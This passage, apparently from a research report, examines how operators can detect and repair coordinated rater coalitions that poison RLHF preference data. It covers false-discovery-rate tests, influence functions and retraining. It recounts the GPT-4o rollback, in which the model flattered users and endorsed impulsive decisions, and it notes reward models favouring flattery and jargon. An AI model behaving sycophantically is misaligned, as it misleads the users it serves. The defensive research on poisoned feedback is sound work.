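| Pessimistic median (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Known features that the model can change independently | A limit on one rater's gain from lying | Very large numbers of votes per rater |
| Trimmed fit (Mandal and colleagues) | The operator knows roughly what share is corrupted | An error limit that depends on this share and on coverage | Honest minority votes disappear |
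| Correction terms (Bukharin and colleagues) | Corrupted votes are rare | A limit on each vote's pull | Honest majorities look larger than they are |
| Removing high-impact comparisons | The operator knows the maximum number of false votes | A limit on the damage from the votes that remain | Loss of informative comparisons |
| Trusted judgements (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Random assignment, and reliable raters who share the operator's standards | Works even if most raters are hostile | Many ratings per person, and the operator's taste becomes the standard |
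| Agreement between camps | A coalition can't place members in every camp | Support from one camp counts for less | Many items remain undecided |

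## Telling gaming from honest disagreement

Several of the aggregation methods above reduce the influence of honest minorities, and removing raters eliminates it. Before acting on a flag, an operator has to work out whether the rater is gaming the feedback or sincerely disagrees with the majority. This is difficult because nobody can look up which response a rater ought to have preferred.

### Why an unusual rater may be worth hearing

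Suppose 20 raters compare two answers about drug doses, and 19 prefer the more confident one. The twentieth, a pharmacist, knows that this answer is dangerous. Her vote is the most useful of the 20, but a test for disagreement would flag it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that people who disagree with the majority are sometimes better informed, or have a particular stake in the answer.

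Disagreement between raters is clearly an error only if the operator has told them how to decide. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, explains that using disagreement to measure quality assumes such instructions. If the operator wants raters' own views, careful raters may still disagree a lot. Preference projects often combine instructions with personal judgement. A rubric may put accuracy before style but leave the choice between two accurate answers to taste, so the operator can check the judgements about accuracy but not the choices based on taste.

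Even experts judging the same things often disagree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), groups of five experts compared Chinese paintings. On average, an expert's ranking matched the group's on 79% of pairs. The group's ranking included that expert's votes, so agreement with the other four was probably lower.

### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are right depends on how rare gaming is:

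share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 - π)f)

Here π is the share of raters who are gaming, s is the share of them that the test catches, and f is the share of honest raters it flags. In variant B of the worked example, flagging everyone with six or more target comparisons catches all ten coalition members. It also flags 1.7% of honest raters if items arrive at random, or 8.8% if their interests vary as much as in the earlier example.

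| Coalition members in the pool | Honest raters flagged at 1.7% | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if interests vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 3 | 76% | 37% |
| 10 of 2,000 | 33 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 of 20,000 | 331 | 3% | 0.6% |

The coalition also does less harm in a larger pool. Its 60 votes raise the trait's share from 40% to 48% among 200 raters, but only to 41% among 2,000. Sanctions are less accurate in the larger pool, but there is less need for them unless the coalition grows too.

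The operator could flag only those who also chose the trait every time. If every honest rater had the same 40% chance of choosing it, this would almost always clear all 33 of the honest raters flagged in the pool of 2,000. But if a third of honest raters chose the trait 80% of the time and the rest chose it 20% of the time, about three honest raters would still be flagged, and roughly ten flags in 13 would be right. Nearly all the raters wrongly flagged would be people who sincerely like the trait.

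### Correcting for many tests

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as in the earlier examples, makes the test too strict to catch variant B. With 2,000 raters and a 1% threshold, the count test would flag only people with at least 12 target comparisons, twice as many as variant B's members make.

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less demanding. The FDR is the expected share of flags that are wrong, so a 10% limit allows about ten wrong flags in a list of 100. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for m raters and a limit of q:

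1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than kq/m.
3. Flag the first k raters.

In variant C, with 200 raters and a 10% limit, the ten members have by far the smallest p-values. The cut-off for an eleventh rater is 11 × 0.1/200, or 0.55%. An honest rater with seven target comparisons has a p-value of 0.45%, which is below the cut-off, so that rater is also put on the list. On average, about one honest rater has that many.

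In variant B, each coalition member's p-value is 1.7%. Even if 13 raters have p-values that low, the cut-off is 0.65%, so the procedure will usually flag nobody. To catch the coalition, the operator would have to accept an FDR of about 25%, or about 77% in the pool of 2,000. These figures closely match the shares of wrong flags in the table, although the operator doesn't need to know how many raters are gaming to use the procedure.

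Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, applied FDR control to people who compare pairs of items. They looked for raters who favour the left or right option regardless of what it contains. Their model is:

recorded preference = θ_i - θ_j + γ_a + random error

θ_i and θ_j are the scores of the left and right items, and γ_a is rater a's leaning towards the left, which is zero for most raters. For each rater, the method adds a "knockoff", an artificial variable that resembles the real one statistically but has no effect on the votes. It then relaxes a penalty that holds all these variables at zero and records which of the pair becomes non-zero first.

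For an unbiased rater, the real variable and its knockoff are equally likely to come first. The number of knockoffs that come first is therefore an estimate of the number of wrong flags, and the method sets its threshold so that an estimated 10% of flags at most are wrong.

In simulations with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the method found at least 48 of the biased raters on average. Between 9.5% and 12.6% of the raters it flagged were not biased, which was slightly above the 10% limit in most settings. The basic version doesn't guarantee that limit because it controls a slightly different quantity, but a stricter version does.

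The results on real data are a reason for caution. In a comparison of universities, the method flagged 36 of 340 raters, including one who had cast a single vote, which can't reveal a habit. In another dataset, where people judged which of two texts was harder to read, two raters had each chosen the left-hand text six times out of six. The method flagged the one who agreed with the overall ranking three times, but not the one who agreed five times. That makes sense for reading difficulty, but on a matter of taste it would mean that a rater was flagged partly for disagreeing with the majority.

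An operator could adapt the model by having γ_a represent a rater's leaning towards the trait instead of towards the left-hand side. FDR control would then limit the share of flagged raters who have no real leaning. But an honest dissenter does have a real leaning, so flagging them would count as a correct discovery. A 10% FDR therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the flagged raters are gaming.

### What filters on unusual raters remove

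Removing honest raters who like the trait can distort the result more than a coalition does. Suppose the 190 honest raters each make six target comparisons, and opinion is divided as before. Removing everyone who chose the trait all six times would exclude about 26% of those who like it and almost none of the others. Honest support would fall from 40% to 34%, a shift of six percentage points, which is twice the shift the coalition causes in variant A.

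Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of filtering for consistency in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured each person's inconsistency on a topic by dividing the variance of the scores by the variance expected if that person's scores were grouped at random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Keeping only that half would therefore also remove many of the more lenient raters.

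The reported change in the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with the verdicts from all raters, the majority's verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, these two counts add up to roughly 18.6%, and removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only about 11%. Some close verdicts would also change with a random half of the raters.

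Their measure can also count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Someone who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 has a higher variance on that topic than someone who scores both 90. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves a reward model.

Some dataset builders already use disagreement to filter raters or items. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes an annotator of German TikTok comments who passed the attention checks but whose agreement with the others was only slightly better than chance on one question. The researchers apparently dropped that person. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which introduces a reward-model dataset, instead removed the 15% of samples on which annotators couldn't agree. That doesn't penalise individual dissenters, but it excludes contested subjects and would let a coalition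 delete comparisons by creating disagreement about them.

There is little evidence on whether such filters remove minority groups more often. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) cites earlier work which found that majority voting suppresses the views of under-represented groups, such as older crowdworkers, but that finding is about outvoting people rather than removing them. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. Their filter would therefore probably not remove one of these groups much more often than another, though they couldn't rule out small differences.

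In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom sincerely disagreed with the majority on some items. Methods that assume one correct answer per item recovered the majority's opinions well but lost more of the minority's as the two groups disagreed more often. Their own method, also called NUTMEG, allows a separate answer for each group and estimates how often each annotator responds carelessly. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method.

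Those correlations were similar for majority and minority annotators, but a filter could still treat the two groups differently. If MACE lowered every minority annotator's score by the same amount, more of that group would fall below a fixed threshold, even though the correlation within the group wouldn't change.

NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as input. Ivey and colleagues suggest that an operator could infer groups from annotators' behaviour, but this could help a coalition, because ten accounts that vote alike might be treated as a group whose preferences the method preserves.

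### Honest groups that look coordinated

Jha compared crowdworkers with experts on 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts, counting ties, on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%. If an operator had used the experts' verdicts as known answers, both crowdworkers would have named the wrong winner about once in 11 comparisons. Across the whole dataset, though, the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

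Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out. Jha calculates that switching from one group to the other would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time, so having only six models made a match much more likely. Flagged raters' votes may therefore still be harmful even if they produce the same ranking as everyone else's. Jha expects the differences to matter for reward models, which learn from individual comparisons, but did not test this.

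Tests for coordination could also flag the crowdworkers even if none of them were gaming the feedback. Switching between crowdworkers and experts typically changed a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. With 6,000 votes on a model, that is about three times the standard error, so a test comparing crowdworkers with an expert baseline could find a clear difference.

Working conditions could produce similar patterns. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters prefer. If a share f of the votes comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their support for a trait by δ, the trait's share of all votes rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the rise is three points, the same as in variant A. The paper proposes an audit and has no rater data, so these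 figures are only illustrative.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make correlated judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for how much this increases the variance of a group's average:

design effect = 1 + (n - 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between their judgements. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. A thousand raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and a test that assumes independence underestimates chance variation by a factor of about 4.6. Researchers haven't measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so an operator would have to estimate it from past data before trusting a group test.

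The proposed audit looks for preferences that drift during a session or as raters see more distressing material, and for changes across many raters after an event such as a new rubric. There is no reason to expect a coalition's support for its target to grow with hours worked. If raters strained by long hours or distressing material agree with each other, a filter that flags disagreement will miss them and may remove the rested raters who judge differently.

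### Evidence that separates dissent from gaming

| Observation | Careless rater | Honest dissenter | Coalition member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair shown twice | Often changes the answer | Usually gives the same answer | Usually gives the same answer |
| Votes on related subjects | Close to random | Show the same taste | Often look like other people's |
| Reasons when asked | Vague or missing | Refer to details of the responses | Generic, or similar across accounts |
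| Items the operator assigned | Close to random | Show the same taste as on chosen items | May look ordinary if the target is a particular item or model |
| Accounts that rate the same items | Little overlap beyond chance | Some overlap through shared interests | Repeated overlap with the same accounts |

Repeated pairs identify only carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, making up 5% to 8% of that person's items. At that rate, a rater with 100 comparisons would see only five to eight repeats, so the operator would need to add more after the rater is flagged.

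Comparisons on related subjects are more informative. Suppose people who sincerely like flattery also choose the more encouraging of two unflattering answers 60% of the time, while coalition members, like everyone else, choose it 40% of the time. If a flagged rater chooses it in 12 of 20 such comparisons, that result is about five times as likely from someone who sincerely likes flattery as from a coalition member. If the flagged group has three honest raters for every ten coalition members, the result raises the chance that this rater is honest from 23% to about 60%.

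Raters' written explanations of their choices can show whether they read the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices. If the operator asks every rater for explanations, it can compare a flagged rater's with ordinary ones without appearing to accuse anyone. But raters may invent a reason after choosing, or use a language model to write a convincing one. Poor writing is also weak evidence against a rater who is working in a second language.

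Operators can assign comparisons to check whether a rater's preference for a trait depends on having picked the comparison. Suppose a rater preferred the trait in all six target comparisons they picked, but in only eight of the 20 that the operator assigned. Someone who sincerely preferred it 80% of the time would have about a one in 10,000 chance of preferring it in eight or fewer of the assigned comparisons. Sincere taste alone would be a poor explanation for this gap, though people may also pick comparisons on which they have unusually strong opinions.

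If the coalition's target is a trait, its members may support it on assigned items too. The operator could give 20 new target comparisons to each of the 43 people flagged in the pool of 2,000, and keep the flag on anyone who chooses the trait at least 19 times. This would take 860 votes, less than 0.5% of the dataset. If a third of the 33 honest raters choose the trait 80% of the time, on average fewer than one will remain flagged. If all ten coalition members always vote for the trait, the share of correct flags will rise from 23% to about 93%.

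A cautious member could escape this test by choosing the trait only 80% of the time. That would reduce the coalition's influence, because two votes in ten would go against its goal. But the operator could then no longer use the votes to tell members from honest dissenters, and would need other evidence, such as repeated co-rating or shared payment details.

### From flag to sanction

A review should collect evidence beyond the votes that raised the flag, and any sanction should begin with the mildest step that protects the data. A workable order is:

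1. **Check the system.** Look for a new rubric, an unusual batch or a fault in the interface. When Xu and colleagues investigated image raters who always clicked left, they found that the platform had selected the left button by default.
2. **Collect new votes.** Assign repeated pairs, target comparisons and related subjects, while continuing to pay the rater. If the risk is urgent, temporarily give the rater's votes on the suspected subject less weight.
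3. **Have a person examine the record.** Include some unflagged raters without telling the reviewer which they are. If the reviewer also finds many of them suspicious, the review isn't reliable enough to support sanctions.
4. **Ask the rater.** Explain which votes caused concern and allow time for a reply. The operator can do this without revealing the exact threshold or naming other accounts. A reply might reveal specialist knowledge, a misunderstood instruction or software that several raters use.
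5. **Choose a response.** This might be no action, more guidance, a limit on influence over one subject, or exclusion. Someone other than the first reviewer should hear any appeal.

Existing projects use parts of this process. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) flagged people who selected "Not harmful" more than 35 times, among other signs, because careless raters could do this and still pass the attention checks. This rule can also flag someone who sincerely sees little harm, but a flag only led to a manual inspection, in which reviewers examined the person's submissions and any explanatory comments before deciding whether to keep the data.

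*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* mainly responded to quality problems with more guidance, but removed over 350 annotators who failed several checks. A smaller penalty is to discard only the work in doubt. In a project described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), each batch of 40 questions contained five quality checks, and researchers dropped any batch in which the annotator failed two or more, which removed 12% of the data.

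If the review confirms gaming, the operator still has to decide which past votes to remove and whether to retrain the model.

### How much evidence a sanction should need

A strict policy sanctions people on moderate evidence, while a lenient one waits until gaming is very likely. The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. If wrongly sanctioning an honest rater does harm H, and leaving a gaming rater alone does harm M, a sanction is worthwhile when:

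probability of gaming > H / (H + M)

If H is three times M, the threshold is 75%. The count test alone would narrowly meet it in the pool of 200, where 76% of flags are correct, but would fall far short in the pool of 2,000.

The argument for strictness is that a few votes can decide a close contest, and the resulting model may influence far more people than rated its training data. Waiting for near certainty also helps patient coalitions, which leave little evidence on any one account. If an operator can reduce a rater's influence without accusing them or cutting their pay, H is lower and the operator can act on weaker evidence.

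Lenience protects the honest disagreement that the operator is paying to collect. Paid raters who are wrongly sanctioned may lose income, and those who remain may learn to vote the way they expect the majority to. The data would then contain guesses about other people's preferences. Coalition members can adapt to a strict rule by copying the majority on most items, but honest dissenters have no reason to hide their views. A coalition that dominates a subject, as in variant C, could make the honest majority look unusual and get them sanctioned.

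The two policies can apply at different stages. A review is a small burden and can clear raters who were wrongly flagged, so an operator can reasonably start one even when only a quarter of flags are right. Excluding a rater should require much stronger evidence, including some that doesn't depend on which side the rater favoured.

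## Measuring the effect on the reward model and repairing it

A review can confirm gaming without showing whether the votes changed the reward model. In variant A, the coalition moved the pooled share by only three percentage points, and a neural network may learn more or less from such a shift than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the reward model without the suspected votes.

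### Retraining without the suspected votes

In variant B, removing the ten coalition members lowers the score difference between responses with and without the trait from -0.07 to -0.41, a drop of about 0.34. The operator can compare this with the effect of removing ten raters at random, which typically changes the difference by about 0.03.

That comparison slightly overstates the evidence against the coalition, because its members cast 60 target votes and ten random raters cast about 22. If the operator instead removes 60 target votes at random, the difference typically moves by about 0.04, still far less than a third of a point.

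With a real reward model, the operator has to train a separate model for each random removal. If the flagged raters had no special effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that removing them shifts the trait's score further than any of 19 random removals. Lowering that chance to 1% takes 99 random removals. Using a smaller model trained on the same data makes this practical, but it may respond differently from the full-sized one. Two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models, so the operator should average several runs or keep the random settings the same across runs.

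A large shift shows that the votes affected the model, but not that anyone was gaming the feedback. Raters flagged for supporting a trait will appear to have pushed the model towards it even if they were honest. For example, if there is no coalition and the operator removes ten honest raters who chose the trait in both of their target comparisons, the score difference falls by 0.14, about six times the typical change from removing ten raters at random.

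### Probing the model with paired responses

A neural reward model has no single score for flattery, so the operator needs a way to measure how much the trait adds to a response's score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, do this with pairs of responses that differ mainly in one trait:

1. Take a question and an ordinary answer to it.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to strengthen the trait and change as little else as possible.
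3. Have it rewrite that version to take the trait out again. Both versions have now been through a rewrite, so side effects of rewriting are less likely to favour one of them.
4. Score both versions with the reward model, and ask people which they prefer.

Researchers tested reward models on five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of responses. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Random choices would conflict with it about 50% of the time, and the models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness.

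These gaps arose without a coalition. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses used jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly than that slight preference would justify. So an operator who finds that a reward model favors flattery more than people do hasn't found evidence of gaming. A better test is to compare how reward models trained with and without the suspected votes score the same pairs.

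The operator should record the difference between the two scores as well as which response wins. In variant B, the response without the trait usually wins whether or not the coalition votes, so the number of wins might barely change. But the average score difference would move by about a third of a point, enough to multiply the trait's odds by 28 in the earlier idealised calculation.

### Estimating the effect of each comparison

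Influence functions avoid most of the retraining by estimating how the trained model would change if one comparison had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The operator first needs a small validation set, a collection of trusted comparisons that shows how the model ought to judge the trait. The influence of training comparison i is then:

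influence = -(g_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, which shows how changing each of the model's weights would affect that loss. g_val is the same gradient for the validation set. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive result means that counting comparison i more heavily in training would make the model worse on the validation set.

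For a language model, H is too large to invert exactly, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took about a minute and a half.

To test the method, they reversed some of the votes in a public dataset to favour longer or more flattering responses. The influence scores detected the length-biased votes with an AUC of 0.80 and the flattery-biased votes with an AUC of 0.711, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each comparison. An AUC of 0.711 is too low for automatic removal. If the scores of biased and unbiased votes follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the unbiased votes catches about 31% of the biased ones. Because only 4.17% of the votes in the flattery test were biased, about seven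 in eight flagged votes would be unbiased.

The method is more useful for choosing which comparisons a person should review first. In the original dataset, with no planted errors, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons flagged as most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They agreed with the recorded vote in 38 of the flagged comparisons and called the other 15 ties.

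The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when they came from a different dataset. The operator also has to choose the trait in advance. If the coalition helped choose the validation set, its own votes would look helpful and honest votes would look harmful, so the comparisons should come from a solicited sample or a trusted reviewer.

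An operator can investigate raters by adding up the influence of each person's votes. The totals could show that a few raters caused much of the shift, though honest dissenters would rank high too. Min, Lee and colleagues tested individual votes rather than raters, so we don't know how well the totals would work.

Adding up influences also underestimates a large group's effect, because each remaining vote matters more as others are removed. In variant B, 212 votes support the trait, so removing one lowers the score difference by about 1/212. Multiplying by the coalition's 60 votes gives 0.28, somewhat below the true 0.33. In variant C, the same calculation gives 0.66 for 300 votes, but the true figure is 1.09.

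In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate which votes matter most to a Bradley-Terry ranking, then test the effect by removing those votes and refitting the scores exactly. Their method checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two, was enough to change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena.

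The method can miss some sets of influential votes, but any change it reports is real. Those two votes may be honest, since any vote can be decisive when the leaders are nearly tied. An operator who finds that a few votes decide a result has a reason to collect more votes, regardless of who cast the original ones.

### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Developers usually check a new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions covering many subjects. In one experiment by Hillel and colleagues at MIT, the model scored 63.2% on a general knowledge test before training and 62.9% after, even though the trained model chose a planted false claim in 97% of two-option questions and gave it in 93% of free answers. The researchers put the planted answers directly into the training data, which a user could not do, but the benchmark would not have revealed the false claim if users had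 planted it either.

A benchmark averages over so many subjects that damage to one barely changes the overall score. If 2% of the questions concern the coalition's subject and the model's accuracy on those falls from 60% to 40%, the overall score drops by only 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. The score may not change at all if no question covers the subject.

Benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a model's average RewardBench score from 84.3% to 75.7%. Since changing half the labels lowered the score by less than nine points, 60 votes out of 20,000 are unlikely to have a noticeable effect on it.

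### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after such a failure got past the company's checks. The feedback came from ordinary users rather than a coalition, and OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its benchmarks for behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its term for telling users what they want to hear. It gave the users' positive reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called that decision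 wrong.

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also one of the new training rewards. Users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in testing too, so the test was unlikely to detect the problem. A coalition could exploit the same weakness by voting for the new model during the test. At least one release test therefore has to use judgements from outside the feedback system, such as ratings of paired responses by a solicited sample of people.

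It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account includes no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal. The company could have run one before release to measure how much the signal contributed.

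OpenAI's response was fast once it recognised the problem:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

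Changing the instructions reduced much of the harm while the company prepared the full rollback. The company could restore the old model quickly because it still had a working copy. But it learned of the problem from the behaviour of a model already in wide use. A coalition that promoted an obscure false claim might not prompt enough complaints for anyone to notice within three days.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. These changes would also help against a coalition, as long as the company tests for the behaviour the coalition is targeting.

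### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the operator loses | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier model | Every other improvement in the update | About a day in the case of GPT-4o |
| Exclude the raters | Their honest votes on other subjects | After retraining |
| Give their votes less weight | Less honest data, but some distortion remains | After retraining |
| Collect the affected items again | Money and raters' time | After new votes arrive and the model is retrained |
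| Add pairs in which the trait loses | Possibly some honest support for the trait | After further training |
| Retrain on the repaired data | Computing time, and possibly good behaviour that the new run fails to reproduce | When both the reward model and the language model are ready |

If the model is doing harm now, the operator should first roll it back to a version that predates the gaming. A patient coalition may have been voting for months, so the operator should keep several old versions and run the paired responses through each before choosing one.

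Deleting votes from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. After excluding raters or reducing their weight, the operator has to retrain the reward model and then use it to train the language model again. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, only the language model needs retraining.

Excluding variant B's ten members removes 1,000 votes, but only 60 of them concern the target. Dropping only those 60 repairs that contest equally well and keeps the other 940. An operator might still drop all 1,000 because the coalition may have had a second target that the operator hasn't found.

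Giving the 60 votes half their normal weight undoes a little under half of the distortion, leaving a score difference of -0.23. This suits cases where the evidence is too weak to justify excluding the votes. Software can also learn how much weight to give each comparison, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this idea to reward models. But the software gives more weight to comparisons that improve results on a chosen target dataset, so that dataset has to be free of the coalition's votes.

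Collecting the affected items again costs more but gives the operator direct evidence of honest opinion. A small clean sample can also correct votes that the operator keeps. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each rating. One, μ, is the chance that a truly positive judgement appears as negative, and the other, ν, is the chance of the reverse. The corrected share is:

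true share = (recorded share - ν) / (1 - μ - ν)

If variant B's coalition members had voted like other raters, about 264 of the 440 target votes would have gone against the trait. The coalition changed 36 of those, or 13.6%, into votes for the trait. With ν at 0.136 and μ at zero, the formula corrects the recorded share of votes for the trait from 48% back to 40%.

An operator doesn't know these rates, so *CleanRM* trains a small network to estimate them. It estimates the rates that make the corrected ratings resemble clean ratings of similar responses. The reward model is then trained with a loss function that accounts for the estimated errors.

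Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of three public datasets as clean feedback and added errors to the rest. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised R² from 0.38 to 0.48 on one dataset and from 0.65 to 0.80 on another. On the third, ordinary training scored -0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average, and their method scored 0.34.

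These were simulated errors in ratings of single responses, not coordinated votes on pairs. A general clean sample may also contain too little about the coalition's subject. In the worked example, a clean sample of 5% of the dataset would have 1,000 votes, but only about 20 would be on target comparisons. The share of those 20 votes favoring the trait would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, more than the eight points by which variant B's coalition moved the result. The operator should therefore collect most of the clean votes on the suspected subject.

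A language model can write pairs in which the trait loses, so adding them is quicker than collecting new votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the losing response from existing comparisons, rewrote it to include a trait, and trained the reward model to keep ranking it below the winner. The average rate of conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

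For flattery, however, the rate of conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers explain that the models already favoured flattery less than people did, so the new pairs moved them further from people's preferences. The same could happen in the worked example, where 40% of honest votes support the trait. If the trait loses in every added pair, the reward model may learn to score it lower than honest raters would. The operator needs an estimate of honest support to know when to stop adding pairs.

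### Why user feedback is worth keeping

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a reason for an operator to keep using user feedback after an attack rather than have language models judge the responses instead. They collected real conversations in which users had objected to an answer, and asked models to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection.

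With the user's feedback, a large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%. The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge the two versions. The judge preferred the successful version in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that relied on this judge would often have rewarded the worse answer.

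The figures from real conversations are uncertain because they depend on another automated check of whether each problem had been solved, and that check agreed only weakly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a separate test with planted errors, kappa was 0.81. In that test, the large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The judge preferred the correct version in 54.6% of the cases where the model fixed the error only with feedback.

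The feedback in this study was written objections, which carry more information than a vote or a thumbs-down, so the study is stronger evidence for keeping users' comments than for keeping every vote. But users often know whether an answer solved their problem, and a language model that reads only the text may not. In variant B, an operator who discarded all the feedback to remove the coalition's 60 target votes would also lose 19,940 others.
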